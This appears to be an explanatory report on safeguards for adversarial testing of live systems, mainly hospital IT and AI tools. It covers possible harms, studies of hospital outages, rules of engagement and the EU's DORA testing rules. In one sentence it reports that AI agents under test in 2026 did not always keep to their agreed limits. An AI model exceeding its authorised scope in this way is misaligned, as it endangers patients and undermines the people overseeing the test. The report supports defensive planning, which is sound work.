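# Safeguards for adversarial testing of live systems

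## What adversarial testing of a live system is, and what can go wrong

Adversarial testing means attacking a computer system on purpose, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before someone hostile does. Its broadest form is red teaming, in which people or programs act as an adversary against a system and often against the organisation that runs it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. The US National Security Agency applied the idea to computers in the 1980s by having teams probe its classified systems.

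A penetration test is a narrower exercise, an authorised attempt to break into a defined set of computers or networks. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), the standard US government guide, describes testers who imitate real attacks to find ways around a system's security features, often using attackers' tools and working against real data. The authorisation covers only certain systems and actions, known as the test's scope, and the same actions outside that scope are an intrusion.

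A live system, which engineers usually call the production system, is one that real users or patients depend on while testers attack it. A replica is a separate copy, built so that damage to it harms nobody. Official definitions of red teaming are closer to testing a live system than a replica. In the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a *red team* shows the effects of successful attacks "in an operational environment", and a *red team exercise* takes place under real-world conditions.

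### Why anyone tests a system in use

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages property and purchasing for the US government, requires testers to attack the production environment, or a pre-production one if the system is new (*Conducting Penetration Test Exercises*, 2024). Attacking a replica would seem safer, but GSA adopted the rule in 2012 so that tests would reflect the risks of the system under review. Any exception needs the approval of the agency's chief information security officer.

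The case for that rule is that a copy may lack the live system's exact configuration and its connections to other systems. Scarfone and colleagues note that test and production environments usually differ, so testers who use only a test environment can miss vulnerabilities. Connections matter because a hospital program exchanges data with many others. Parts that are safe individually can be unsafe together, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) makes this point about AI systems in particular.

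*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, 2021) gives some idea of how much connections matter to a prediction model. The model used health records to estimate patients' risk of catching an infection in hospital. Over twelve months of prospective use, covering 26,864 hospital encounters, it separated high-risk from low-risk patients slightly less well than it had on stored data from the year before. Most of the loss came from changes in how programs accessed, extracted and transformed the data, not from changes in the patients or their care. The loss was small, though, and nobody was attacking the model, so the result doesn't show how far a copy and a live system would diverge under attack.

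Load is much easier to imitate than the behaviour of staff. *Design and implementation of a natural language processing system* reports that the servers for a program that extracts information from clinical notes were tested with the traffic of up to 100 simultaneous users before the program's trial at University College London Hospitals. According to Scarfone and colleagues, a test that the IT staff do not know about gives a better picture of everyday security because nobody is on heightened alert. It also carries more risk, since staff who know of a test can help to limit its effects.

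Most AI testing has not been done on live systems. Majumdar and colleagues write that AI red teaming usually happens in controlled settings with the developer's help, and they criticise it for focusing on the model alone. Drawing on an earlier literature review, Sinha and colleagues report that none of its 69 papers on conventional red teaming described an attack on an AI component, while its 99 papers on AI red teaming did not report scanning or breaking into the surrounding software. For a hospital's AI tool, both the AI and the surrounding software need testing, because an attacker will take whichever route is easier.

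### Five kinds of harm

Türpe and Eichler (2009) write in *Testing Production Systems Safely*, from their experience as penetration testers, that a test can damage or disturb the system, its environment or its users. Skill reduces this risk, but Scarfone and colleagues judge that it can never remove it. In a hospital, it helps to distinguish five kinds of harm, though accident records are needed to establish how often each occurs.

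A test can destroy or alter data. For example, a tester checking whether an intruder could write to the health record might succeed by overwriting a real patient's list of allergies, which would make the record dangerous to rely on.

Adversarial testing can interrupt a service, because any direct contact with a system can make it halt unexpectedly. Even a scan that only checks which programs are accepting network connections can do this. If the halted system stores a hospital's medical images, surgeons may have to wait for them.

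Adversarial testing can expose private data. For example, a tester may copy a list of patients to prove that a break-in worked, which puts a second copy of the list on a laptop that someone may lose.

Testing can also harm people outside the organisation. A tester who probes every wireless device within range may reach a visitor's phone or a neighbouring clinic's equipment, whose owners never agreed to the test. GSA therefore treats connections to third parties as out of scope until the third party consents, and requires system owners to warn cloud and internet providers beforehand.

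The last kind of harm is a wrong clinical decision. If a tester lowers a blood-test result to see whether a sepsis model can be fooled, and a nurse then sees a reassuring score for a patient who is getting worse, treatment may start late. This can happen while every computer in the building runs normally. Security specialists traditionally classify harms as losses of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under that scheme this event is a loss of integrity, the same as a misspelt address, even though it is the harm that matters most to the patient.

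### Two pathways through a hospital

How soon someone would notice a harm depends on where it occurs. In a CT scan, for example, the scanner measures X-rays from many angles, and its computer turns the measurements into a stack of cross-sectional images labelled with the patient's name and number. The images go over the hospital network to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores scans and delivers them to the people and programs that read them. An AI tool receives a copy, checks it for a finding such as bleeding in the brain, and sends back a flag that may move the scan up the reading list. A radiologist then reads the images and writes the report that the treating doctor acts on.

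| Step | What a test could break | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| CT scanner | The control computer freezes in the middle of an examination | The radiographer, at once |
| Imaging archive | Nobody can open images; or a test file replaces a real scan or ends up under the wrong name | Everyone who needs images, within minutes, if the archive stops; perhaps only a radiologist comparing old and new images, if a scan is wrong |
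| AI tool | The tool stops, or returns a wrong flag | A radiologist who reads the scan independently; possibly nobody, if a missing flag looks the same as "nothing found" |
| Radiologist | An urgent scan waits, or a false flag sways the reading | The treating doctor, when the report does not fit the patient |

A prediction model calculates a risk score, such as a patient's chance of sepsis, from data in the health record. At intervals, a program extracts some of the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and prescriptions and passes them to the model. If the score crosses a threshold, an alert appears on a nurse's screen, and the nurse examines the patient or calls a doctor.

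| Step | What a test could break | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Health record | An invented value lands in a real patient's chart, or the record slows down | A clinician who knows the patient; every user, if the record is slow |
| Prediction model | Missing or altered inputs give a plausible but wrong score | Nobody on the ward; a data team, if one watches the scores |
| Alert | It appears for the wrong patients, or fails to appear | Nurses, if there are too many; probably nobody, if one is missing |
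| Nurse | False alarms take up time, or a check comes too late | Colleagues, the next shift, or anyone who sees the patient decline |

Staff notice a stoppage quickly because their own work stops, but a wrong value can leave the screen looking normal. Research on accidental faults in clinical alerts gives little reason to expect that someone will spot it. *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, a legal analysis of faulty decision software, quotes a 2016 study by Wright and others which concluded that malfunctions are widespread and that hospitals' checks are inadequate to catch them before they reach users. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine cases from a range of healthcare organisations. Some alerts fired when they should not have, and others failed to fire. A common cause was an error in the lists of ways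 to give a drug.

Clinicians may not report even a visible false alarm. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, one of 15 clinicians interviewed at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston often disagreed with the sepsis flag and could not recall it ever catching a new case. That is one person's experience, but a clinician who shares it would have no reason to report another false flag. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for finding malfunctioning alerts across a large health system, which suggests that users do not report them all. Testers who alter data therefore need to keep their own list of every change, because they cannot count on ward staff to notice changes that were never reversed.

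### Four settings for a test

Testers can choose how close to the live system they work. There are roughly four settings, each more realistic and more dangerous than the last.

The safest option is an offline copy, meaning the model or program alone, on a machine connected to nothing, with stored data. Testers can repeat an attack thousands of times, measure its effect exactly and break whatever they like. Ordinary security testing has an equivalent in password cracking, where testers take away a file of scrambled passwords and try to recover them, with little or no effect on the system the file came from. However, an offline test leaves out everything around the program. *A Standards‐Based, Cloud‐Hosted CDS System for Gonorrhea Treatment and HIV Screening* describes a decision aid and sets out what each stage of its testing could not show. The first stage, a check of the program's logic,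 involved no transmission of data. An offline copy can also still cause harm if the stored data came from real patients, because someone could leak the data.

A replica or simulation restores the system's surroundings. It may reproduce the record system, the network and the screens, and sometimes the people, with clinicians working through invented cases in a mock ward. The London team first installed its program in a version of the hospital's record system that had no link to the live one and contained no real patients. *Reconciling Allergy Information in the Electronic Health Record After a Drug Challenge* describes a second stage that used real patients' data but discarded every change the next day. In *Human factors and systems simulation methods to optimize peri-operative EHR design*, simulations before the launch of a record system for surgical care produced 475 recommendations. However,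 the organisers could not always tell what the software teams had changed between rounds, a typical weakness of replicas. The decision-aid developers found that their test environment's data formats did not necessarily match those of the hospital's record. These examples show that replicas expose faults before they reach patients, but they all tested ordinary function, with nobody trying to do damage.

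Silent running means running a model on current patients' data while hiding its output from those who treat them. It exposes the model to the hospital's real connections, load and untidy data. *Agile Acceptance Test–Driven Development of Clinical Decision Support Advisories* describes a team that monitored a new emergency-department alert in the production system for about 24 hours before any clinician could see it, checking its behaviour on both real and test patients. Users filed no complaints after the alert became visible, which is reassuring, although the studies of faulty alerts suggest that users don't reliably notice faults. Silent running cannot show what a nurse would do with a wrong score. It is also poorly suited to attacks, because doctors can still see, and may act on, a false laboratory value that a tester has put into the chart. Testers can instead alter a duplicate of the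 data stream or use synthetic patients, which are invented records marked as such. Some hospitals forbid even synthetic patients. The developers of the gonorrhoea and HIV tool were barred by policy from creating artificial cases in the production record, so they could test little there.

The remaining setting is a live test with limits, in which testers attack the system in use but keep to a set scope and agreed hours, avoid certain techniques, and follow written rules of engagement that include conditions for stopping. The precautions Türpe and Eichler list include the choice of test cases, partial isolation of subsystems and organisational measures. Scarfone and colleagues recommend a particularly useful limit, which is to stop when the next action would cause damage, so that testers show the damage is possible without causing it. Limits protect people only if the tester keeps to them,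 and AI agents under test in 2026 did not always do so.

Only a live test covers the connections, load, configuration and unwarned staff together, but it still falls short of a real attack. GSA says most penetration tests last a few weeks, while an attacker may spend months or years gathering information and has no reason to avoid techniques that crash machines. Because the testers stop before doing damage, they learn that they could have shut down the archive but not how the radiologists would have coped. To learn that, the hospital has to return to simulation or use records of real outages.

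A live test and tests in safer settings can each reveal some things that the others cannot, and the most informative evidence would come from trying the same attack in more than one setting. Before a hospital lets anyone attack a system that patients depend on, it needs to know how much of the information from a live attack it can get without exposing anyone to the effects.

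## Accident records and studies of hospital outages

Three industrial accidents are a standard warning about careless testing of live systems. Duggan (2005) described them in *Penetration Testing of Industrial Control Systems*, written for Sandia National Laboratories, a research centre of the US Department of Energy. Two began with a ping sweep, which sends a short message to every address on a network to learn which machines answer. One sweep ran on a network that controlled robotic arms nine feet (2.7 metres) long. An arm whose controller was on standby started up and swung through 180 degrees, and the person in the room escaped injury only because they were out of its reach. The other sweep, run to inventory the machines in a chip factory, froze a system that controlled production, and the factory lost wafers worth $50,000.

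The remaining accident happened during a penetration test, not a routine scan. A gas utility had hired consultants to test its office network, and they strayed into a part that connected directly to the pipeline controls. The controls locked up, and the utility could not send gas to its customers for four hours.

Duggan gives no dates, places or sources for these accidents. NIST repeats them in SP 800-82, its guide to the security of industrial control systems, but this is not independent confirmation. It is easier to check that a scan can crash an industrial controller. Students run such a scan in Northwest State's *Nmap*, the notes for a college exercise named after a common scanning program, to see why scanning a system in use calls for caution.

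### Why a harmless probe can stop a machine

A modern office computer can answer thousands of pings without its user noticing. Industrial controllers stay in service much longer, so their processors are often generations old, and Duggan warns that a scan can easily overload them. Many controllers are also on slow networks that scan traffic can swamp. If one small processor both answers messages and times a machine's movements, a burst of messages may make it miss a step.

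Programming errors are the other weakness. A controller in normal use receives only a few kinds of message from a few other machines, so an error in how it handles other messages can go unnoticed for years. A scan sends a much wider range of messages and may be the first thing to trigger the error. The damage depends on what the machine controls. Staff can restart a frozen office computer and lose little, but restarting a production line doesn't recover the ruined wafers.

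Like these controllers, CT scanners and infusion pumps run special-purpose software, often for many years, and normally exchange data with only a few other systems. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* (Straw, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 59 studies, reports that intensive care has a particularly dense collection of such devices, including networked ventilators, monitors, pumps and dialysis machines. The industrial accidents do not show how often a hospital's own devices would fail under a scan, but they are a reason to treat a device as fragile until the manufacturer, or a trial on a spare unit, shows otherwise.

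Duggan instead proposes collecting the same information without sending any traffic to the working system. Testers can read the lists of connected machines that network switches and routers already keep, trace the cables, or listen passively to existing traffic. They can check a machine's software versions from its own console and compare them with published lists of vulnerabilities. If they need an active scan, they can run it on a duplicate system. These methods take more work than a sweep, but Duggan thinks they yield most, if not all, of the same information.

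### Crowding at the hospitals next door

Researchers have studied cyberattacks and faulty software updates to learn what happens to patients when hospital systems stop. Much of the evidence concerns ransomware, malicious software that locks an organisation out of its systems until it pays. On 1 May 2021, ransomware infected a health organisation with four hospitals in San Diego County, California. The organisation lost the use of its electronic records and imaging systems, staff went back to paper, and ambulances took emergency patients elsewhere. The disruption lasted four weeks.

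Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023), in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*, studied where some of those patients went. They compared 19,857 visits to two emergency departments at a neighbouring organisation, which the ransomware had not infected, in the four weeks before the attack, the four weeks it lasted and the four weeks after.

| Measure at the two neighbouring departments | Before | During | After |
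|---|---|---|---|
| Average visits per day | 218 | 251 | 239 |
| Ambulance arrivals | 1,741 | 2,354 | 1,920 |
| Patients who left before a clinician saw them | 158 | 360 | 260 |
| Median wait for a treatment room | 21 min | 31 min | 23 min |
| Median stay in the department, patients admitted to hospital | 614 min | 822 min | 680 min |
| Confirmed strokes | 22 | 47 | 28 |
| Median time from arrival to CT scan, suspected strokes | 19 min | 18 min | 20 min |

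Ambulance arrivals rose by 35 percent, and the number of people who gave up waiting more than doubled. The median total time that emergency departments across the county turned ambulances away rose from 27 hours a day to 47. The two departments had about twice as many stroke patients, but those patients did not wait longer for a CT scan. Staff seem to have protected the most urgent cases while everyone else waited.

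The study had no comparison group in another region, so a seasonal rise in illness could explain part of the change. Daily visits give some reason to suspect this, because they stayed high after the attack and were not statistically different from their level during it. Ambulance arrivals and confirmed strokes are more convincing evidence, since both rose with the attack and fell when it ended. Dameff and colleagues did not measure deaths or lasting disability, so their results show that an outage can crowd a neighboring hospital but not whether the crowding injured anyone.

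Rural patients also have much farther to travel when an attacked hospital cannot treat them. Straw and colleagues cite work on rural hospitals which found that the nearest unattacked hospital was four to seven times farther away for rural victims than for urban ones. The attacks disrupted rural and urban hospitals about equally. In *What happens to rural hospitals during a ransomware attack*, admissions fell in the first week by 14.7 percent at rural hospitals and 16.9 percent at urban ones.

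### Deaths among patients already in hospital

The largest of these studies, *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), linked a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. The database covers 2016 to 2021 and includes 74 attacks that affected 163 hospitals, according to an earlier version of the paper (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay). Patient volume fell by 17 to 24 percent in the first week and recovered within three weeks, according to the published article's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

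Measuring deaths is harder, because an attacked hospital may turn away its sickest patients. The researchers therefore looked at people who were already in a bed when the hospital discovered the attack. These patients differ from the average admission too, since people with long stays are more likely to be in hospital on any given day and tend to be sicker. To remove that difference, the researchers calculated

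effect = (E₁ − D₁) − (E₀ − D₀)

where E is the death rate among patients in hospital when the attack began, and D is the rate among patients admitted in the previous five weeks whose stay had already ended. The subscript 1 marks attacked hospitals and 0 marks comparison hospitals on the same dates. If long-stay patients are sicker by the same amount everywhere, the subtraction cancels it out. The researchers also adjusted for age, chronic illness, intensive care and other characteristics.

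In-hospital deaths rose by 1.27 percentage points relative to similar hospitals elsewhere in the same state, an increase of 34 percent on an average rate of 3.74 percent. Neprash and colleagues found a rise of 1.40 points, or 38 percent on an average rate of 3.64 percent, when the comparison was with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later. These estimates amount to about 13 or 14 extra deaths per 1,000 patients who were in hospital when an attack began. The samples included roughly 278,000 and 1.4 million admissions, but few of those patients were in an attacked hospital when the attack began. The standard error on the first estimate is 0.44 points, so the data are compatible with about 4 to 21 extra deaths per 1,000.

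There are good reasons to believe the attacks did harm. Hospitals could not choose when the attacks came, and in the earlier version the rise was larger in the 31 attacks for which news reports described diverted ambulances or delayed care. The size of the effect is less certain. When Neprash and colleagues left out the two largest attacks, the estimated rise fell from 1.27 points to 1.15, with a standard error of 0.60. McGlave and colleagues had used a broader, unmatched set of hospitals in the same state and found a rise of 0.77 points, or 20.7 percent, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

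They also found no rise in deaths within 30 days, which is awkward because patients killed by an attack should appear in that count too. The measure may be too noisy to show these deaths, or the attacks may have changed where some people died, for instance by delaying a dying patient's discharge. The 34 percent figure is therefore not settled.

Neprash and colleagues detected no rise in deaths among patients already admitted to hospitals near an attacked one. However, Straw and colleagues cite a study of neighbouring hospitals in which survival with good brain function after a cardiac arrest outside hospital fell from 40 percent to 4.5 percent. Cardiac arrests are uncommon, so percentages from a single attack are probably based on few patients. The two findings could both be right, because an ambulance delay endangers someone whose heart has stopped far more than someone already admitted.

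### Which services fail, and for how long

An outage can happen without an attack. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed computers around the world, and technicians had to repair each machine by hand. Tully, Rao and colleagues were already checking every few hours, from outside, whether US hospitals' internet-facing systems responded, and they reported their findings in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025). They counted a disruption when the number of responses from a hospital's addresses fell well below its level over the previous two weeks, or when a connection to its record system stopped responding.

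By that measure, 759 of 2,232 hospitals (34 percent) had disruptions. Tully and colleagues identified 1,098 affected services and classed 239 of them as patient-facing, including imaging archives, fetal monitors and portals where staff view health records. More than half of all the affected services were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. Of the outages timed by scanning addresses, 58 percent ended within six hours and 8 percent lasted more than 48 hours. The researchers could not tell whether hospital staff had a workaround and did not measure effects on patients.

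McGlave and colleagues found that Medicare revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44 percent in the first week of a ransomware attack, the largest drop of any type of outpatient service. A hospital can also lose a service when a supplier's system fails. *AAPM working group on cybersecurity report 438*, a white paper on radiology and radiotherapy, describes attacks on a radiotherapy supplier whose cloud storage served more than 40 health systems. For more than a week, one of these health systems had over 200 cancer patients it could not treat.

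Some dependencies are much less obvious. Straw and colleagues describe a French hospital that cancelled operations because it could no longer verify electronically which instruments were sterile. They also collected social media reports of failed door locks, bed monitors and networked laboratory fridges. Nobody independently verified these reports, so they are more useful for suggesting what a hospital might check than for estimating how often such failures happen.

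Short outages may do less harm. In 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 80 British hospitals, but the attack ended in less than a day. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, found about 6 percent fewer admissions per day at infected hospitals, and Dameff and colleagues report that the analysis found no difference in mortality. These findings fit the idea that duration matters, but WannaCry differed from the American attacks in other ways, and a week of data could easily miss a small number of deaths.

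### How far this applies to a supervised test

Applying the Medicare death rates to a planned test would be a mistake. Ransomware attackers try to disable as much as they can until they are paid, whereas testers work at an agreed time on agreed systems, know what they have just done, and can have someone standing by to restore the service. The attacked hospitals were also unusual. *Characteristics of short-term acute care hospitals that experienced a ransomware attack* found that they were larger and more likely to provide trauma and emergency care.

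The gap is narrower for accidents that last a few hours. The gas utility's stoppage lasted four hours, and Tully and colleagues found a median outage of 5.1 hours in the record-system connections they monitored. A test that goes wrong could plausibly stop one hospital service for as long as the CrowdStrike update did, though it probably wouldn't affect hundreds of hospitals at once.

The expected harm of a test is the probability that it interrupts a service, multiplied by the harm from the interruption. Outage studies give some information about the harm. The accidents Duggan reports show only that the probability is above zero, because nobody counted the scans and tests that passed without incident. Even if a hospital has run 30 comparable tests without an accident, its true accident rate could still be almost 10 percent, at a 95 percent confidence level.

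Accidents also go unreported. Dameff and colleagues point out that an attack can disable the electronic system for reporting harm, and that hospitals worry about legal liability. In the accounts that Straw and colleagues collected, some staff said fear for their jobs had discouraged them from reporting. A consultant who crashes a client's equipment has similar reasons not to report the accident.

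For their monitoring, Tully and colleagues scanned the addresses of live hospital systems about eight times a day for a month, and they describe no harm from it. The case is unusual because the number of probes is roughly known. But the researchers were not looking for damage from their own scans, and the machines were internet-facing, so they already had to withstand constant probes from strangers. The study is therefore little evidence of how an old infusion pump on an internal network would respond to scanning.

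### What a hospital can justify from the evidence

Even without an estimated probability of harm, a hospital has enough evidence to take some precautions. One is to make an inventory of fragile devices before any active scan, using the passive methods that Duggan recommends. The inventory should record what each device controls, whether a duplicate exists, and which routes lead to it from the office network, since the gas consultants caused their accident by following such a route. It should also include services that people don't usually think of as clinical, such as sterilisation records and door locks. The hospital can then use the inventory to help decide which actions the rules of engagement should forbid.

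If a test could stop a hospital's emergency department from accepting ambulances, the ambulance service and the nearest hospitals need to know when it will happen, and the hospital should postpone it if those nearby hospitals are already full. A rural hospital with no others close by has a stronger case for testing on a replica. Hospitals should also consider their suppliers, because a fault in a shared system can affect patients at hospitals that never agreed to a test.

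The evidence also supports a time limit on any interruption, although no study establishes a single safe length. The limit should depend on the most urgent patient who relies on the service. At the departments that Dameff and colleagues studied, the median stroke patient had a CT scan within about 20 minutes of arrival. Someone who arrived at the start of a 20-minute interruption to scanning could wait twice as long, so even a short interruption matters unless another scanner is available. An outpatient booking system could be interrupted for longer with less danger.

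The limit on an outage has to cover the whole time until staff can use the service again, including repairs. Many hospitals recovered long after CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update, because withdrawing it did not restart their computers. Testers should therefore find out how long a restart takes, preferably on a duplicate system, and subtract that from the limit. If restarting the imaging archive takes 15 minutes and the hospital can tolerate a 20-minute outage, testers have five minutes to notice the failure and decide to stop.

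## Written rules for testing systems in use

When a test interrupts a hospital service, someone has to decide within minutes whether to stop, which leaves little time to argue about who has the authority. Testers and the organisation they attack settle such questions in the rules of engagement, which NIST (2008) defines as the "detailed guidelines and constraints" established before a security test starts.

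Scarfone and colleagues treat rules of engagement as an extension of an ordinary assessment plan. Both cover which systems are in scope, who may test them, the practical arrangements, sensitive data, and what to do if something goes wrong. Rules of engagement also authorise actions that the organisation's own policies normally prohibit, such as breaking into one of its servers. The rules lower the organisation's risk of an accidental disruption and let the testers show that management knew what they were going to do.

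Most organisations keep their rules private, but GitLab, which runs a platform for software developers, publishes its *Red Team Rules of Engagement*. Readers can use it to compare the standard clauses with the choices of a working red team.

### Authorisation, scope and exclusions

In the template that Scarfone and colleagues provide, authorisation starts with the test team's leader and the organisation's senior managers signing to confirm that they understand the test's scope and limits. Testers who want to depart from the rules need specific permission, normally in writing, from a signatory or someone in command. Scarfone and colleagues also recommend involving lawyers in every intrusive test, partly to settle who is liable for damage.

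The scope clause lists the systems that testers may attack, usually by network address. A wrong address could put a stranger's computer on the list, so before they begin, testers should check that every public address belongs to the organisation. A separate exclusion list names systems that they must leave alone, such as a payroll database that is too important for a particular kind of test. Anything outside the scope is already forbidden, but the exclusion list is still useful because a scope clause often gives a whole range of addresses, which may include a fragile machine.

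GitLab's red team may attack any company-managed system without asking first, except that company laptops are out of scope until their users opt in. Staff who want any other system left out have to request it. This broad permission may suit a software company with a permanent in-house team. A hospital is safer if it lists what testers may attack and excludes everything else, because under GitLab's rule an infusion pump that nobody remembered to exclude would be a legitimate target.

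The rules also have to describe permitted actions. For example, Scarfone and colleagues want a plan that includes password cracking to state whether testers will copy the password file or intercept passwords on the network. Prohibitions need the same precision. A ban on creating or modifying files leaves less room for argument than a ban on "harmful changes". If testers may install files, the rules should state what happens to those files afterwards.

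Many of GitLab's prohibitions protect staff privacy. The red team does not read anyone's browsing history, attack home networks, deceive staff by telephone, or use a camera or microphone without its owner's explicit permission.

The organisation also has to choose how aggressive the test will be. In *Planning for Information Security Testing*, ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security managers, suggests that the owner of an industrial control system that has never been scanned should look for known vulnerabilities and use the results to strengthen the system before starting a full penetration test. Even that first step needs care, because scans alone have stopped old controllers.

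### Timing and contacts

Tests often take place in the evening, when fewer people are using the system. Scarfone and colleagues also advise against testing during upgrades or other changes that affect security. However, fewer engineers may be available at quiet times if something breaks. GitLab's red team generally avoids attacking at weekends and on holidays so that it does not call out incident staff outside working hours.

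The rules should name every tester and give main and alternate contacts for both the testers and the organisation. Scarfone and colleagues also want the rules to list the IP addresses of the testers' machines, so that administrators can distinguish the test from a real attack. In a covert test, most administrators do not have that list, so they may report a breach to outside bodies, or block a range of addresses and accidentally cut off legitimate users. Testers can avoid the accidental blocking by attacking from an internet connection that nobody else uses. Someone who knows about the test has to stop any false report before it leaves the organisation.

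If an ordinary employee asks whether suspicious activity is the work of GitLab's red team, the team will neither confirm nor deny it. GitLab's *How the Red Team Operates*, last revised in May 2026, explains that staff who could ask would lose the chance to practise responding to an attack. Security directors and more senior staff can ask in a private channel, and any manager can submit a formal request.

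When someone asks through the private channel whether suspicious activity is the red team's, the team pauses its covert activity until it can give a definite answer. If the activity is not theirs, the person who asked can extend the pause while colleagues deal with what may be a real intruder. If it is theirs, they follow a plan written before the operation. They might continue in secret while an informed manager limits the response, continue openly, give up access to the systems the defenders have found, or end the operation.

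### Incidents, logs and data

Scarfone and colleagues recommend that the rules define an incident, give the criteria for halting the test, and name the person who can allow it to resume. They advise halting the test until the organisation has dealt with the incident, although in many cases only testing on the affected systems has to stop. Their template has a place for the halting criteria but does not supply any, so each organisation has to write its own.

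If GitLab's red team suspects that it has affected a live system, it suspends the related activity and immediately tells everyone who knows about the operation. It then calls the engineer on duty if the system needs repair, and the cause is investigated afterwards. This low threshold is sensible, but it depends on the testers noticing a problem. Testers at a hospital may be unable to see a radiologist's screen, so they could continue while images load slowly or appear under the wrong name. A stop condition based on a measurement, such as how long the imaging archive takes to deliver a scan, would let the hospital halt the test without relying on the testers' judgement.

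Testers should log every command with the time, the tool, and the source and target machines. If a system fails during the test, the log helps establish whether the testers caused the failure. Testers can also use the log to identify changes they need to reverse.

Test results need protection because they describe exactly how to break in. Scarfone and colleagues recommend encrypting them, restricting access, and eventually destroying them beyond recovery. Each tester should also have a separate administrator account, which the organisation can monitor and then disable. If GitLab's red team breaks into an employee's account or laptop, it shows that person the complete log of what it did.

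### The European Union's rules for financial firms

Some of the strictest public rules for live tests apply to banks and other large financial firms in the European Union. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected firms to undergo threat-led penetration testing (TLPT), in which testers imitate the attackers each firm is likely to face. Article 26 of the act, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT*, normally requires a test at least every three years. The tests "shall be performed on live production systems" that support critical or important functions, so a firm cannot test only a replica.

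The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. It follows TIBER-EU, a framework for red teaming financial firms that the European Central Bank updated in 2025 to match DORA. The firms covered include systemically important banks, securities depositories, and payment institutions that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. Supervisors can exempt a firm if its risks or importance do not justify a test. The stated reason for limiting the requirement is that these tests are themselves complex and risky.

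| Stage | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | The firm submits a project plan, then a scope document approved by its management body | Within 3 and 6 months of the authority's notice |
| Threat intelligence | Outside specialists study likely attackers and propose scenarios | Typically about 4 weeks |
| Attack | Testers carry out at least three scenarios and report every week | At least 12 weeks |
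| Review | Testers and defenders each write a report, then replay the attack together | 4 weeks for the testers' report, 10 for the rest |
| Repair | The firm submits a summary and a plan to fix the weaknesses | Within 8 weeks of the authority's notice that both reports are complete |

The control team is the small group inside the firm that knows about the test and manages it. Its lead is responsible for daily decisions. The European Commission wants the team's members to have deep knowledge of the firm, enough seniority, and access to the management body. The defenders, known as the blue team, are not told about the test. A public authority also assigns a test manager and at least one alternate, who follow every phase. The authority must approve the scope and the attack plan, so the firm cannot exclude everything important from the test, and the testers cannot choose their methods alone.

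Before the attack, the control team assesses the risks and consults the test managers. The European Commission requires it to consider interruptions and corrupted data caused by the testers or by the defenders (the blue team), who may disconnect a working system to contain an attack they believe is real. If the blue team detects the test, the control team must be told, and it contains the response where necessary. The assessment must also cover leaks of sensitive information, effects on third parties, and the possibility that testers fail to restore a system completely. During the test, the control team must keep reviewing the possible effects on the wider financial sector.

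The regulation requires an external team to have a manager with at least five years' experience in penetration testing and red teaming, and at least two other testers with two years each. Together they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. They also need insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. If a firm cannot find a team that meets these criteria, the European Commission allows exceptions, but the firm must reduce the extra risk and record how. Some firms may use their own staff who have worked there for at least 12 months. Significant institutions may use only external testers, according to *DORA*, guidance from Austria's financial supervisor, the FMA.

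Testers may not take part in "unauthorised destruction of equipment", "uncontrolled modification of information and ICT assets", or "intentionally compromising the continuity of critical or important functions". They also may not add out-of-scope systems or disclose results without authorisation. The wording leaves some gaps because it allows controlled changes to live data and bans disrupting continuity only when the disruption is intentional. An accidental disruption therefore does not breach that clause, which is why the European Commission also needs rules on risk assessment, suspension, and restoration.

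The ban on disruption creates a practical difficulty because at least one of the attack scenarios must involve a loss of service. Testers can deal with this by agreeing on objectives that can be met without interrupting the service. The regulation calls these objectives flags. A flag might be access to the controls that would shut down a payment system.

### Help for testers who get stuck

The control team can give testers information or access, known as a leg-up, to help them reach the next stage of an attack. The European Commission permits this when testers cannot advance on their own and there is no reasonable alternative, for example because time or resources have run out. The attack plan lists the leg-ups that testers may need, and the control team and test managers must approve any additions.

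Leg-ups save time and can also work as a safeguard. Suppose testers want to find out whether an intruder could get from a hospital's office network into its imaging archive and alter scans. They have found a weakness in the archive's login program, but exploiting it might crash the archive. The control team could give them a login instead, which would let them skip the dangerous step and still learn whether the archive limits what that account can do, whether anyone notices unusual activity, and whether they could reach the scans.

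Without this option, the testers would have to take the risk or stop. If they stopped, the hospital would learn nothing about its later defences, which may be its most important. The regulation does not describe leg-ups as a way to avoid danger, but it requires testers to respect ethical and legal boundaries. Testers cannot take a step on their own if those boundaries forbid it, so the safeguard fits the definition reasonably well.

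A test that uses a leg-up does not show that a real attacker could get past the login. Hiding the leg-up would exaggerate the weakness, so the European Commission requires testers to list every one they receive. The hospital can try the skipped step on a replica. Even if that attempt fails, the findings about the archive still matter, because an attacker might get a login another way, such as by stealing a password.

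### Suspension and restoration

The control team lead may suspend a test in exceptional circumstances that risk damaging data or equipment, or disrupting the firm, its suppliers, or the financial sector. However, the lead is not obliged to do so, and the European Commission sets no measurable threshold at which the test must stop. The safeguard therefore depends on one person recognising the danger in time.

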